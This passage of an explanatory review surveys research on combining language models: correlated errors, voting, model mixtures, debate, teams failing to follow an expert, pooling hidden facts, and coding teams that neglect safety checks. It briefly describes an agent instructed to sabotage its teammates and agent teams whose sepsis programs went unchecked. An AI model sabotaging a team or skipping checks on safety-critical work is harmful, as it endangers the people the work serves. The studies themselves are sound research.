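The correlations in forecasting are higher still. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. At the models' average correlation of 0.77, three models are equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 2.1. The human figures come from other research, so the comparison is rough, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

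### Why pairs of models are not the whole story

A correlation describes pairs of models, but the success of a vote depends on how errors overlap across the whole team. Suppose models A, B and C answer four true-or-false questions. The table shows which of them are wrong in two invented cases.

| Question | Wrong in case 1 | Wrong in case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nobody | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
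| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both cases, each model is wrong on two of the four questions and each pair is wrong together on one, so the correlation between any two models' errors is zero and the effective team size is three. But a majority vote gets one question right in case 1 and three in case 2. Every question in case 1 has at least one model that gets it right, while only three of the four do in case 2.

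Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that correlations between pairs of models cannot, in general, determine how often all the models fail at once. That rate matters because a vote, or any other rule that returns one of the models' answers, can't succeed on a question that every model got wrong, so it can do no better than the truth-wins level.

Chen measured this limit for 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On 330 competition mathematics problems, all the models were wrong on 17, or 5.2 per cent. The best model solved 83.6 per cent of the problems, and 94.8 per cent were solved by at least one model, so a perfect way of choosing between the answers would have beaten the best model by about 11 percentage points.

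As in class tests, lucky guesses can inflate the truth-wins level on multiple-choice questions. Chen found that at least one of 52 models correctly answered each of 130 multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science. When the options were removed from 79 of these questions, there were ten that every model got wrong.

The same caution applies to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. A majority vote scored 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but that figure may overstate what the models knew between them. If each question has four options, 15 people guessing at random will include someone with the right answer 98.7 per cent of the time. The models didn't guess independently, since those that missed a question chose the same wrong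 option 87 per cent of the time. Still, it is hard to say how much of the gap between 84.3 and 98.4 per cent any rule for combining answers could recover.

### What a vote leaves unused

A team can also consist of copies of one model. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (September 2026) tested how much this helps, sorting the problems by Steiner's task types. They ran teams of up to 30 copies of each of 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The table gives the average results for the 13 models on five right-or-wrong tests.

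| Test | One copy | At least one of 30 copies | Vote of 30 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 34.3% | 54.4% | 34.3% |
| GSM-Hard (the same with larger numbers) | 18.0% | 28.9% | 19.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 29.7% | 47.1% | 32.1% |
| MMLU-Hard (difficult knowledge questions) | 52.4% | 67.7% | 52.9% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 83.1% | 88.4% | 83.7% |

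At least one of 30 copies of a model was right on 54.4 per cent of GSM8K problems. If the copies succeeded independently, Lorge and Solomon's formula would predict at least one to be right on nearly every problem. The shortfall shows how often the copies fail on the same problems.

The vote doesn't even achieve the gain from 34.3 to 54.4 per cent. Suppose that on a particular problem a model gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer 50 per cent of the time. Among 30 copies, at least one will almost certainly be right, but the wrong answer will usually get the most votes. As the team grows, its vote settles on the model's most common answer. Fortuna and Bertalanič used this explanation to predict the result of the vote for each model, test and team size, with an average error of about half a percentage point.

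Making the copies' answers more varied didn't help either. The researchers raised one model's temperature, which controls how random its choices are. With 30 copies, at least one was right on 8 to 14 per cent more of the questions in each test, but the vote's accuracy stayed within 2.3 points of a single copy's. Most of the added variety consisted of new wrong answers.

These were small models, with 3 to 20 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and they were told to answer before explaining. One model answered that a householder needed six logs to keep the pipes from freezing, then correctly worked out in its explanation that four would do. Such prompts lower a model's score and may also make voting less useful. Two of the 13 models reasoned before answering anyway, and they gained 7.2 and 2.8 points from having 30 copies vote. The other 11 gained at most one point.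 The table is therefore a poor guide to how much voting would help the strongest current models, which reason at length before they answer.

### Mixing different models

A vote among different models can beat the best of them, but usually only if they are about equally good. If three models are each right 70 per cent of the time, independently of one another, their majority vote is right 78 per cent of the time. If one is instead right 90 per cent of the time and the other two 60 per cent, the average is still 70 per cent and the vote is right 79 per cent of the time. That is 11 points worse than the best model, because the two weaker models sometimes outvote it.

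Fortuna and Bertalanič found this problem in real mixed teams. They tried all 56 ways of choosing five of their eight strongest models, picked the one that scored best on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. That team's vote scored 83.2 per cent, 22 points above its members' average but below the strongest member's 86.8 per cent. A team of five models from different developers, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, beat its average member by 7.8 points but fell 2.5 points short of its best.

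Chen likewise formed every possible trio from 15 recent models. On average, a trio's vote scored lower than its best member, by about 2 points on a mix of easy tests and 10 points on a harder one.

Mixing models worked better for rough estimates of quantities that nobody can look up, where the team averages its members' answers. Together, the five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had an average error of 1.45 powers of ten, or a factor of about 28. The most accurate member alone had an error of 1.80, or a factor of about 63, and five copies of one model did no better than 1.70. The mixed team had strong synergy on these questions but not on the right-or-wrong ones, because a weak member's estimate can still move the average toward the true value, while its wrong vote only counts against the right answer.

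A larger study two months later makes this result look like an exception. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, analysed 2.5 million estimates from 15 models with up to 72 billion parameters. They formed 4,928 mixtures of two to five models, and only 4 per cent had a lower error than their best member. None significantly beat a team of copies of the most accurate model. A mixture of five models of similar accuracy had 6.6 per cent less error than teams of copies of each, but its lead over the team of copies of its best member was small enough to be chance.

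In the September experiment, by contrast, mixing reduced the average member's error by about a quarter. The papers capped very large errors at different levels and used different mixes of prompts, which may explain part of this gap. The September team also had no outstanding model, so its best member was easier to beat.

The Krogh–Vedelsby identity helps to explain why mixing did so little in the larger study. All 15 models tended to overestimate quantities below a million and underestimate those above a billion, so their errors often lay on the same side of the truth, as in the second set of estimates in the table. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 different models would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. For copies of one model, the correlation was 0.91, and 30 copies were equivalent to 1.1 independent models.

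One of the September questions, how far the people of Australia would reach if they joined hands in a line, shows such a shared error. The reference answer was about 46 million metres. Five copies of one model all multiplied the population by an arm span, but four of them reported a result about ten times smaller than the product they had calculated. One copy answered 25 million metres, but the team's answer was only about 4.5 million because it was an average of all five, taken in powers of ten.

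### Blending the answers or picking one

Voting and averaging need answers that a program can count or add up, so for an essay or a plan, a model has to combine the answers. In 2024 Junlin Wang and colleagues introduced a method for this called Mixture-of-Agents. Several different models answer a question, the models in the next layer read all the answers and write new ones, and a final model combines the last set into one reply. They reported that the method wrote better answers than any single model.

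In 2025 another team tested Self-MoA, which keeps this design but replaces the different models with repeated samples from one strong model. Self-MoA often did better than the mixture of different models. According to Chen, the team attributed this to a trade-off between quality and diversity, in which mixing models helps only when they are similarly good.

Chen's own experiment supports that explanation, though it doesn't blend written answers. Chen compared answers from different models of similar accuracy with repeated answers from the best of them. The correlation between errors was 0.80 for repeated answers and 0.42 for answers from different models. With three answers each, the mixed group did about 2.7 percentage points better on average. On competition mathematics the lead was 2 points, which could be due to chance.

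Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, offer another explanation, which they call the selection bottleneck. They argue that diversity pays only if the step that turns several answers into one is good enough. In their model, this step has a quality between 0, for picking an answer at random, and 1, for always picking the best. The diverse team does better than a strong single model when the quality of this step is above

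(*S* − *M*) / (*B* − *M*)

Here *S* is the average quality of the strong model's answers, *M* the average quality of the diverse team's answers, and *B* the average quality of the best answer in each set.

Suppose the strong model's answers average 80 points, the diverse team's answers average 74, and the best of the team's answers to each question averages 86. The threshold is (80 − 74) ÷ (86 − 74), or 0.5. A picker of quality 0.3 would give the team 77.6 points, which is worse than using the strong model alone, while a picker of quality 0.7 would give it 82.4.

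To test this, Maryanskyy and colleagues gave 42 tasks, including coding, ethics and creative writing, to teams of three models. The diverse team was Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the uniform team was three copies of Opus. A panel of three other models compared each team's final answer with one from a single copy of Opus. The panel had also picked the answers in two of the conditions, so the researchers repeated the comparison with other judges. A win rate of 0.50 means the team did as well as Opus alone.

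| Team | How it reached one answer | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, other judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse | Judges picked one | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Three copies of Opus | Judges picked one | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Diverse | Members voted for one | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Diverse | Claude Sonnet blended them | 0.18 | 0.31 |

The order is what the model predicts, but the researchers compared every team with Opus alone, so they can't say whether the diverse team beat its best member. If the judges preferred GPT-5.4's answers to those of Opus, a team that always picked GPT-5.4's answer would also have a high win rate. DeepSeek's model was the only original judge whose developer had no model in the teams, and it slightly favoured the copies of Opus over the diverse team (0.62 to 0.60).

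The researchers also never had a model blend the answers of three copies of Opus, which would have been the closest test of Self-MoA. The poor result for blending may be partly due to Claude Sonnet, which is generally a weaker writer than Opus. The selection bottleneck is therefore a plausible way to reconcile the two earlier results, and Maryanskyy and colleagues call it a hypothesis.

Their model also assumes that a picker gains nothing by choosing among copies of one model. That seems to have been true of Opus on these tasks, since the second set of judges called every comparison a tie, but it was not true of the small models on GSM8K. There, a perfect picker choosing among 30 copies could have raised the score from 34.3 to 54.4 per cent.

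Choosing a model before seeing any answers seems harder. Chen tested four programs that read a question and chose which of 15 models should answer it. On a mix of tests, perfect choices would have scored 4.4 points higher than always using the best single model. None of the four programs captured a meaningful part of that gain, and one of them, GPT-5-mini, sent every question to the best single model.

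A picker that can read the answers has more information to choose with, especially when it can check them, for example by running a set of tests on a program. This is Laughlin's condition of demonstrability applied to an ensemble, with the picker replacing the group members who must recognise a right answer.

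## Teams of language models that discuss a problem

A program that picks among finished answers cannot improve them, but language models can also read one another's answers, object and revise, as the members of Laughlin's groups did. Developers call each participant an agent, meaning a model that works in its own session, often with tools for searching, writing files or running code. Discussion might lead a team to answers that no member had found alone, but it takes more computation than a vote because every agent has to read what the others write.

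### What debate adds to a vote

In the usual form of debate, each model answers alone, reads the others' answers and then answers again. After a few rounds the team takes a majority vote. To find out what the debate adds, a researcher has to compare that vote with a vote on the models' first answers.

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) made this comparison with teams of five copies of one model, on seven tests that included arithmetic, medicine and common sense. They tried nine debate formats, which differed in who read whose answers and for how many rounds. The table gives average accuracy over the seven tests.

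| Model | One copy | Best of nine debate formats | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Debate was more accurate than a single copy, but a plain vote was more accurate than debate and took less computation. Longer debates tended to do worse. When every Qwen copy read all the others' responses, average accuracy was 73.8 per cent after two rounds and 70.5 per cent after five. A larger Qwen model with 32 billion parameters did about equally well with debate and with a vote.

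Choi and colleagues explain this with an urn model. Suppose each copy has an urn with six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one, and answers by drawing a ball. It then hears five answers, including its own, and adds a matching ball for each. On average, three of the five answers are right, so the urn then holds nine right balls out of 15, still 60 per cent. Individual copies drift toward the right answer or away from it, but their expected accuracy doesn't change. The average accuracy of the real copies also stayed nearly flat from round to round.

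In this model a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one, so right answers have no demonstrability in Laughlin's sense. Choi and colleagues changed the procedure so that any copy that had given the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. After five rounds, average accuracy was 82.9 per cent, well above that of the vote. Nobody could use this procedure in practice because it requires the answer key, but it shows that debate could help if members reliably held on to right answers.

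How a team settles on its answer also affects its results. In the experiments of *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), teams did 2.8 per cent better on knowledge tasks when they had to reach consensus, and 13.2 per cent better on reasoning tasks when they voted.

### Finding the expert and following the expert

Copies of one model have the same knowledge, so they can get little new information from each other. Pappu and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, studied teams whose members had different knowledge. Each team's four agents answered alone, stated their opinions, talked for four rounds, speaking in random order, and then answered again. The majority's final answer became the team's.

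Three of the tasks came from psychology. In two, the team had to rank 15 items by their value for survival after a crash on the moon or a fire on a yacht. The third was a hidden profile about candidates for student body president. The researchers made one agent an expert by giving it all the relevant information, such as the official reasons for ranking each item. Some teams did not know who the expert was, while others received a prompt that named the expert and urged them to start from the expert's ranking.

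The table shows ranking errors, so lower is better. An item that belongs first but comes third adds two to the error.

| Task | Expert alone | Team that doesn't know the expert | Team that knows the expert | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon crash | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Yacht fire | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Teams of four experts did about as well as one expert, so discussion alone did little harm. The drop in performance came from mixing an expert with non-experts.

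Pappu and colleagues divide the shortfall into two parts. The error that disappears when the team is told who the expert is measures its failure to identify the expert, and the rest measures its failure to follow the expert. On the moon task, naming the expert made no difference, so the whole shortfall of about ten points was a failure to follow. On the presidential task, naming the expert removed about 1.6 of the 3.5 points. When the researchers split the hidden information among all four agents, telling them who knew what closed about half the gap. Pappu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is following the expert, which fits their results on the survival tasks better than those on the hidden profile.

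To see why agents didn't follow the expert, the researchers had another model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, label the messages in teams that knew who the expert was. Two people checked 50 conversations and agreed with 94 per cent of the labels. In one conversation, the expert explained that the crew's spacesuits already controlled temperature, so the heating unit should stay low in the ranking. Another agent called these valid points and proposed moving the unit up to eighth as a compromise.

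The more often non-experts proposed a middle position, the further the team fell behind its expert, with a correlation of 0.55 on the moon task and 0.69 on the presidential task. Teams whose non-experts adopted the expert's view fell less far behind. None of these correlations was reliable on the yacht task. Pappu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable makes them compromise, but they did not compare models with and without this training.

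Compromise also explains why larger teams did worse. Among teams of two, four and eight, the gap between team and expert grew with size on all three tasks. If every member's ranking counts equally, the expert has half the influence in a pair and an eighth of it in a team of eight. Equal weighting also limits the harm a bad member can do. When the researchers gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the others, the teams did only slightly worse than usual.

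The researchers also used a program to optimize the prompt. On the moon task, it produced an instruction to copy the expert exactly, which would make discussion unnecessary. The new prompt cut the team's error from 23.2 to 16.8, but the expert alone had an error of 13.6.

Pappu and colleagues contrast their results with those of human groups, which often use a known expert well. But they took the human results from earlier experiments, and the models in these three tasks were Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, both small and now old. The tasks were also designed so that the expert is right, which makes almost every compromise a mistake. When nobody has the official answer, it can be sensible to give everyone's estimate some weight, because errors may cancel.

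### What the benchmark scores show

Pappu and colleagues also gave teams of stronger models five tests on which nobody had planted an expert. They used 100 questions from each:

- MMLU Pro, which covers many academic subjects
- GPQA Diamond, on graduate-level science
- SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions
- Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from specialists
- MATH-500, on competition mathematics

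The expert on each question was a model that got it right alone, so it could be a different model every time.

| Test | Vote without discussion | Team that doesn't know the expert | Team that knows the expert | Best single model | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 83% | 86% | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 73% | 76% | 83% | 78% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 44% | 51% | 60% | 52% | 62.3% |
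| Humanity's Last Exam | 14% | 28% | 36% | 29% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 61% | 63% | 75% | 73.5% | 79% |

Teams that did not know which member was the expert fell 6.3 to 41.1 per cent short of the truth-wins level, shown in the last column. The paper's headline result wrongly presents these figures as the shortfall from the best member, even when teams knew who the expert was. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, (47.5 − 28) ÷ 47.5 is 41.1 per cent. For teams that knew the expert, the same calculation gives gaps of about 4 to 7 per cent on four tests and 24 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam.

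The best single model is a much easier standard to meet. Teams that did not know which model was the expert scored within two percentage points of the best single model on four tests, but were 10.5 points behind on MATH-500. As in the dispute over class tests, the conclusion depends on how the researcher defines the best member.

Teams that knew the expert beat the best single model on four of the five tests, by 5 points on GPQA Diamond, 8 on SimpleQA, 7 on Humanity's Last Exam and 1.5 on MATH-500. But the researchers had used the answer key to choose the expert for each question, so these gains don't show that teams in actual use, which lack that information, would achieve strong synergy. One prompt, apparently the one for SimpleQA, even told the team that the expert's first answer "is known to be correct". A team that copied the named expert every time would have reached the truth-wins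 level, so the 36 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam is further evidence that agents don't follow an expert even when they should.

Discussion beat a vote on all five tests, whereas Choi's copies of one model did better with a vote. This is probably because the members here were more unequal in ability. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 scored 29 per cent alone and the other three models between 12.5 and 15 per cent. When the team voted, the weaker models could overrule GPT-5, and the team scored 14 per cent. After discussion it scored 28 per cent, so GPT-5 must often have persuaded the others. On MMLU Pro, GPQA Diamond and MATH-500, discussion beat a vote by only two or three questions, which could be chance.

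The MATH-500 result is surprising, because Laughlin's theory implies that a right answer should prevail most easily in mathematics. But the other members have to know enough to recognise it, and two of the four models could solve only about a third of the problems. Changing the procedure also brought teams much closer to the best model's 73.5 per cent. Teams that did not know which member was the expert scored 70 per cent with the standard debate format and 71 per cent when agents could decline to speak.

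These teams were diverse because their members came from different training runs. Other researchers create diversity by telling copies of one model to play different people. In *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2025) gave agents an age, gender, ethnicity and occupation. On four tests of common sense and social reasoning, these personas lowered accuracy by an average of 1.35 points in teams of equals and 0.3 points in teams with a leader. The result is weak evidence about cognitive diversity, because the models were small and a persona changes how a model presents itself without adding to what it learned in training.

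### Facts that only one agent has

Agents in a company's systems may have access to different files or records, so a team may need to pool facts that no single agent can see in full. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 hidden profiles to test whether teams can do this.

In one task, four agents must decide whether to evacuate to a hill, to a town beyond a tunnel or to a city across a bridge. They all know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails up the hill. Each agent also knows a different fact: the river is just below the bridge, a dam is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, or a huge fire has blocked the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, leaving the hill, which still has a driveway.

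Across 15 models, teams chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion. A single agent with all the facts was right 80.7 per cent of the time. On three of the tasks, Li and colleagues also tested people:

| | Alone with partial facts | After discussion | Alone with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

GPT-4.1 reasoned better than people when it had all the information, but its teams recovered less of their missing information than human teams did. The strongest teams, all copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 67.1 per cent across the 65 tasks. A model's skill at working alone did not reliably predict how well its teams would do.

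The agents were poor at sharing facts but good at using them once shared. On 18 of the tasks, teams of GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly 3.7 per cent of the time. When the researchers put each agent's facts into its first message, accuracy rose to 92.6 per cent. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rose from 17.3 to 98.2 per cent. Asking GPT-4.1 agents to share everything they knew helped less, raising accuracy to 46.7 per cent on the three tasks in the table.

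A short procedure helped much more. For two rounds, each agent had to state one or two facts that bore on the decision and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summed up the evidence and voted. With this procedure, GPT-4.1 teams were right 80 per cent of the time on the 18 tasks, and two Gemini models reached 73 and 74 per cent. Human groups also do better when they exchange facts before preferences.

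Adding agents to a team did not help. Discussion improved accuracy by 35 points in teams of three and by less than one point in teams of seven, although the teams of seven worked on only five tasks, which differed from those given to the teams of three. On these tasks, a team that shares everything can at best match a single agent that has all the facts, so a team makes sense only when no single agent is allowed to see them all.

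### Two halves of a map

Agents can also fail because they misunderstand one another. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested 32 models on 6×6 mazes. Each of two agents saw a map with about half the squares hidden, but the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move. As a control, a single agent got both maps, so any worse performance by the pair had to come from working together.

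Nearly every model did worse when paired with a copy of itself than when working alone. In one conversation, two copies of Grok 3 both wrote positions on the map as pairs of numbers, but one put the row first and the other put the column first. Neither noticed, because the start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order. Laughlin and Ellis's first condition for demonstrability is that group members share a system of ideas. These agents did not share a coordinate system, so neither could have proved anything about the map to the other.

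The opening message had a large effect. Together, OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini covered on average 77 per cent of the distance to the goal when o3 opened the conversation and 62 per cent when GPT-4.1 mini did. The first message from o3 set out a full scheme for describing the maze and made the starting position clear, while GPT-4.1 mini's only tried to explain what the symbols meant. When GPT-4.1 mini went first, o3 partly copied its vaguer style. A single opening message from o3 also considerably improved the results of two weak agents that then continued without it.

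In the maze, a pair can't do better than one agent with both half-maps, because that agent already has all the information and the rule that both must approve each move only adds work. Davidson and colleagues therefore measured how much collaboration reduces performance, and their experiment can't show whether it would ever improve it.

### Whose job it is to check

When a team divides a job, each member may assume that someone else is looking after the whole, which social psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for it in agents that wrote software.

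The agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even if it treated no one else, the total would be 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to decide which one to sacrifice.

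Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single Claude agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases that the programs caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote them than when a single agent did. The difference was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, and 5 points or less for two less capable models.

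Another model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, noticed that it missed patients and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often than single agents. Across all five models, a single agent's programs caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than a team's. After the researchers adjusted for these three steps, the difference shrank to 4 points, which chance could explain.

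They then changed how the teams worked. Having agents review each other's code or giving them a group chat did not reliably help. The share of cases caught rose by 26 percentage points when one programmer was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change anyone's code. Adding a written safety specification from the manager raised the gain to 32 points, more than enough to catch up with a single agent.

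Teams were also less safe on another task, which involved a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, but by at most 17 points. The smallest gap was 3 points, for Mythos Preview. Diffusion of responsibility explained the difference less well on this task.

These are not failures of problem solving in Laughlin's sense, because no program could meet both goals and the teams' programs saved money. The finding also comes from one company's models and one way of dividing the work. But it shows a process loss that a test with a single right answer would miss, since every programmer could do their own part correctly while nobody checked the result.

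### Work that divides

Most of these tasks end in one answer that a single agent could have worked out. Teams have a better chance when a job consists of many separate parts. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, borrow a formula from computing, Amdahl's law, to predict how much time a team can save. If a fraction *p* of the work can proceed in parallel, *s* workers finish faster than one by a factor of at most

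1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Five agents could finish a task 3.6 times as fast as one if 90 per cent of the work can be done in parallel, 1.7 times as fast if half can, and 1.2 times as fast if 20 per cent can.

Mieczkowski and colleagues tested this with up to five copies of a model on programming jobs of 20 parts each. Teams saved the most time when the parts were independent and almost none when each part depended on the one before, but they usually fell short of the limit. With the parts assigned in advance, the median team worked 1.36 times as fast as one agent. When agents chose their own parts, the median team worked only 0.88 times as fast as one agent, because agents overwrote each other's files and started parts before the earlier ones were ready. The one advantage of letting agents choose was that quicker agents could take over work from a slow one.

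Working faster also took more tokens, the units of text for which AI companies charge. On jobs where most parts depended on earlier ones, teams with assigned parts used 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent and worked 1.13 times as fast. Comparing only hours therefore favours teams of agents, much as Laughlin's count of trials favours groups of people.

Large teams of agents also produced some of the mathematical results of 2026. Mathematics suits a large team because a program can check a finished proof and only one attempt has to succeed. For the same reason, a success doesn't show that the agents gained from working together. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding, then by Lorge and Solomon's formula, 5,000 agents making one attempt each, without communicating, have a 99.3 per cent chance of at least one success. To show a gain from collaboration, researchers would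 have to compare the team with agents working separately and with one agent working for longer, using the same problem and the same total amount of computing.

Laughlin's letters-to-numbers problem would allow a cleaner comparison between teams of models and groups of people. Pappu and colleagues cite his 2002 experiment with it but did not give it to their teams. Experimenters could give it to models just as Laughlin gave it to people, but they would have to decide whether the models may run code. A model that can run code could list every possible coding, cross out those that each reply rules out, and calculate which equation to ask for next. It would make few of the mistakes that human partners catch for one another, so working in a team would help it much less.
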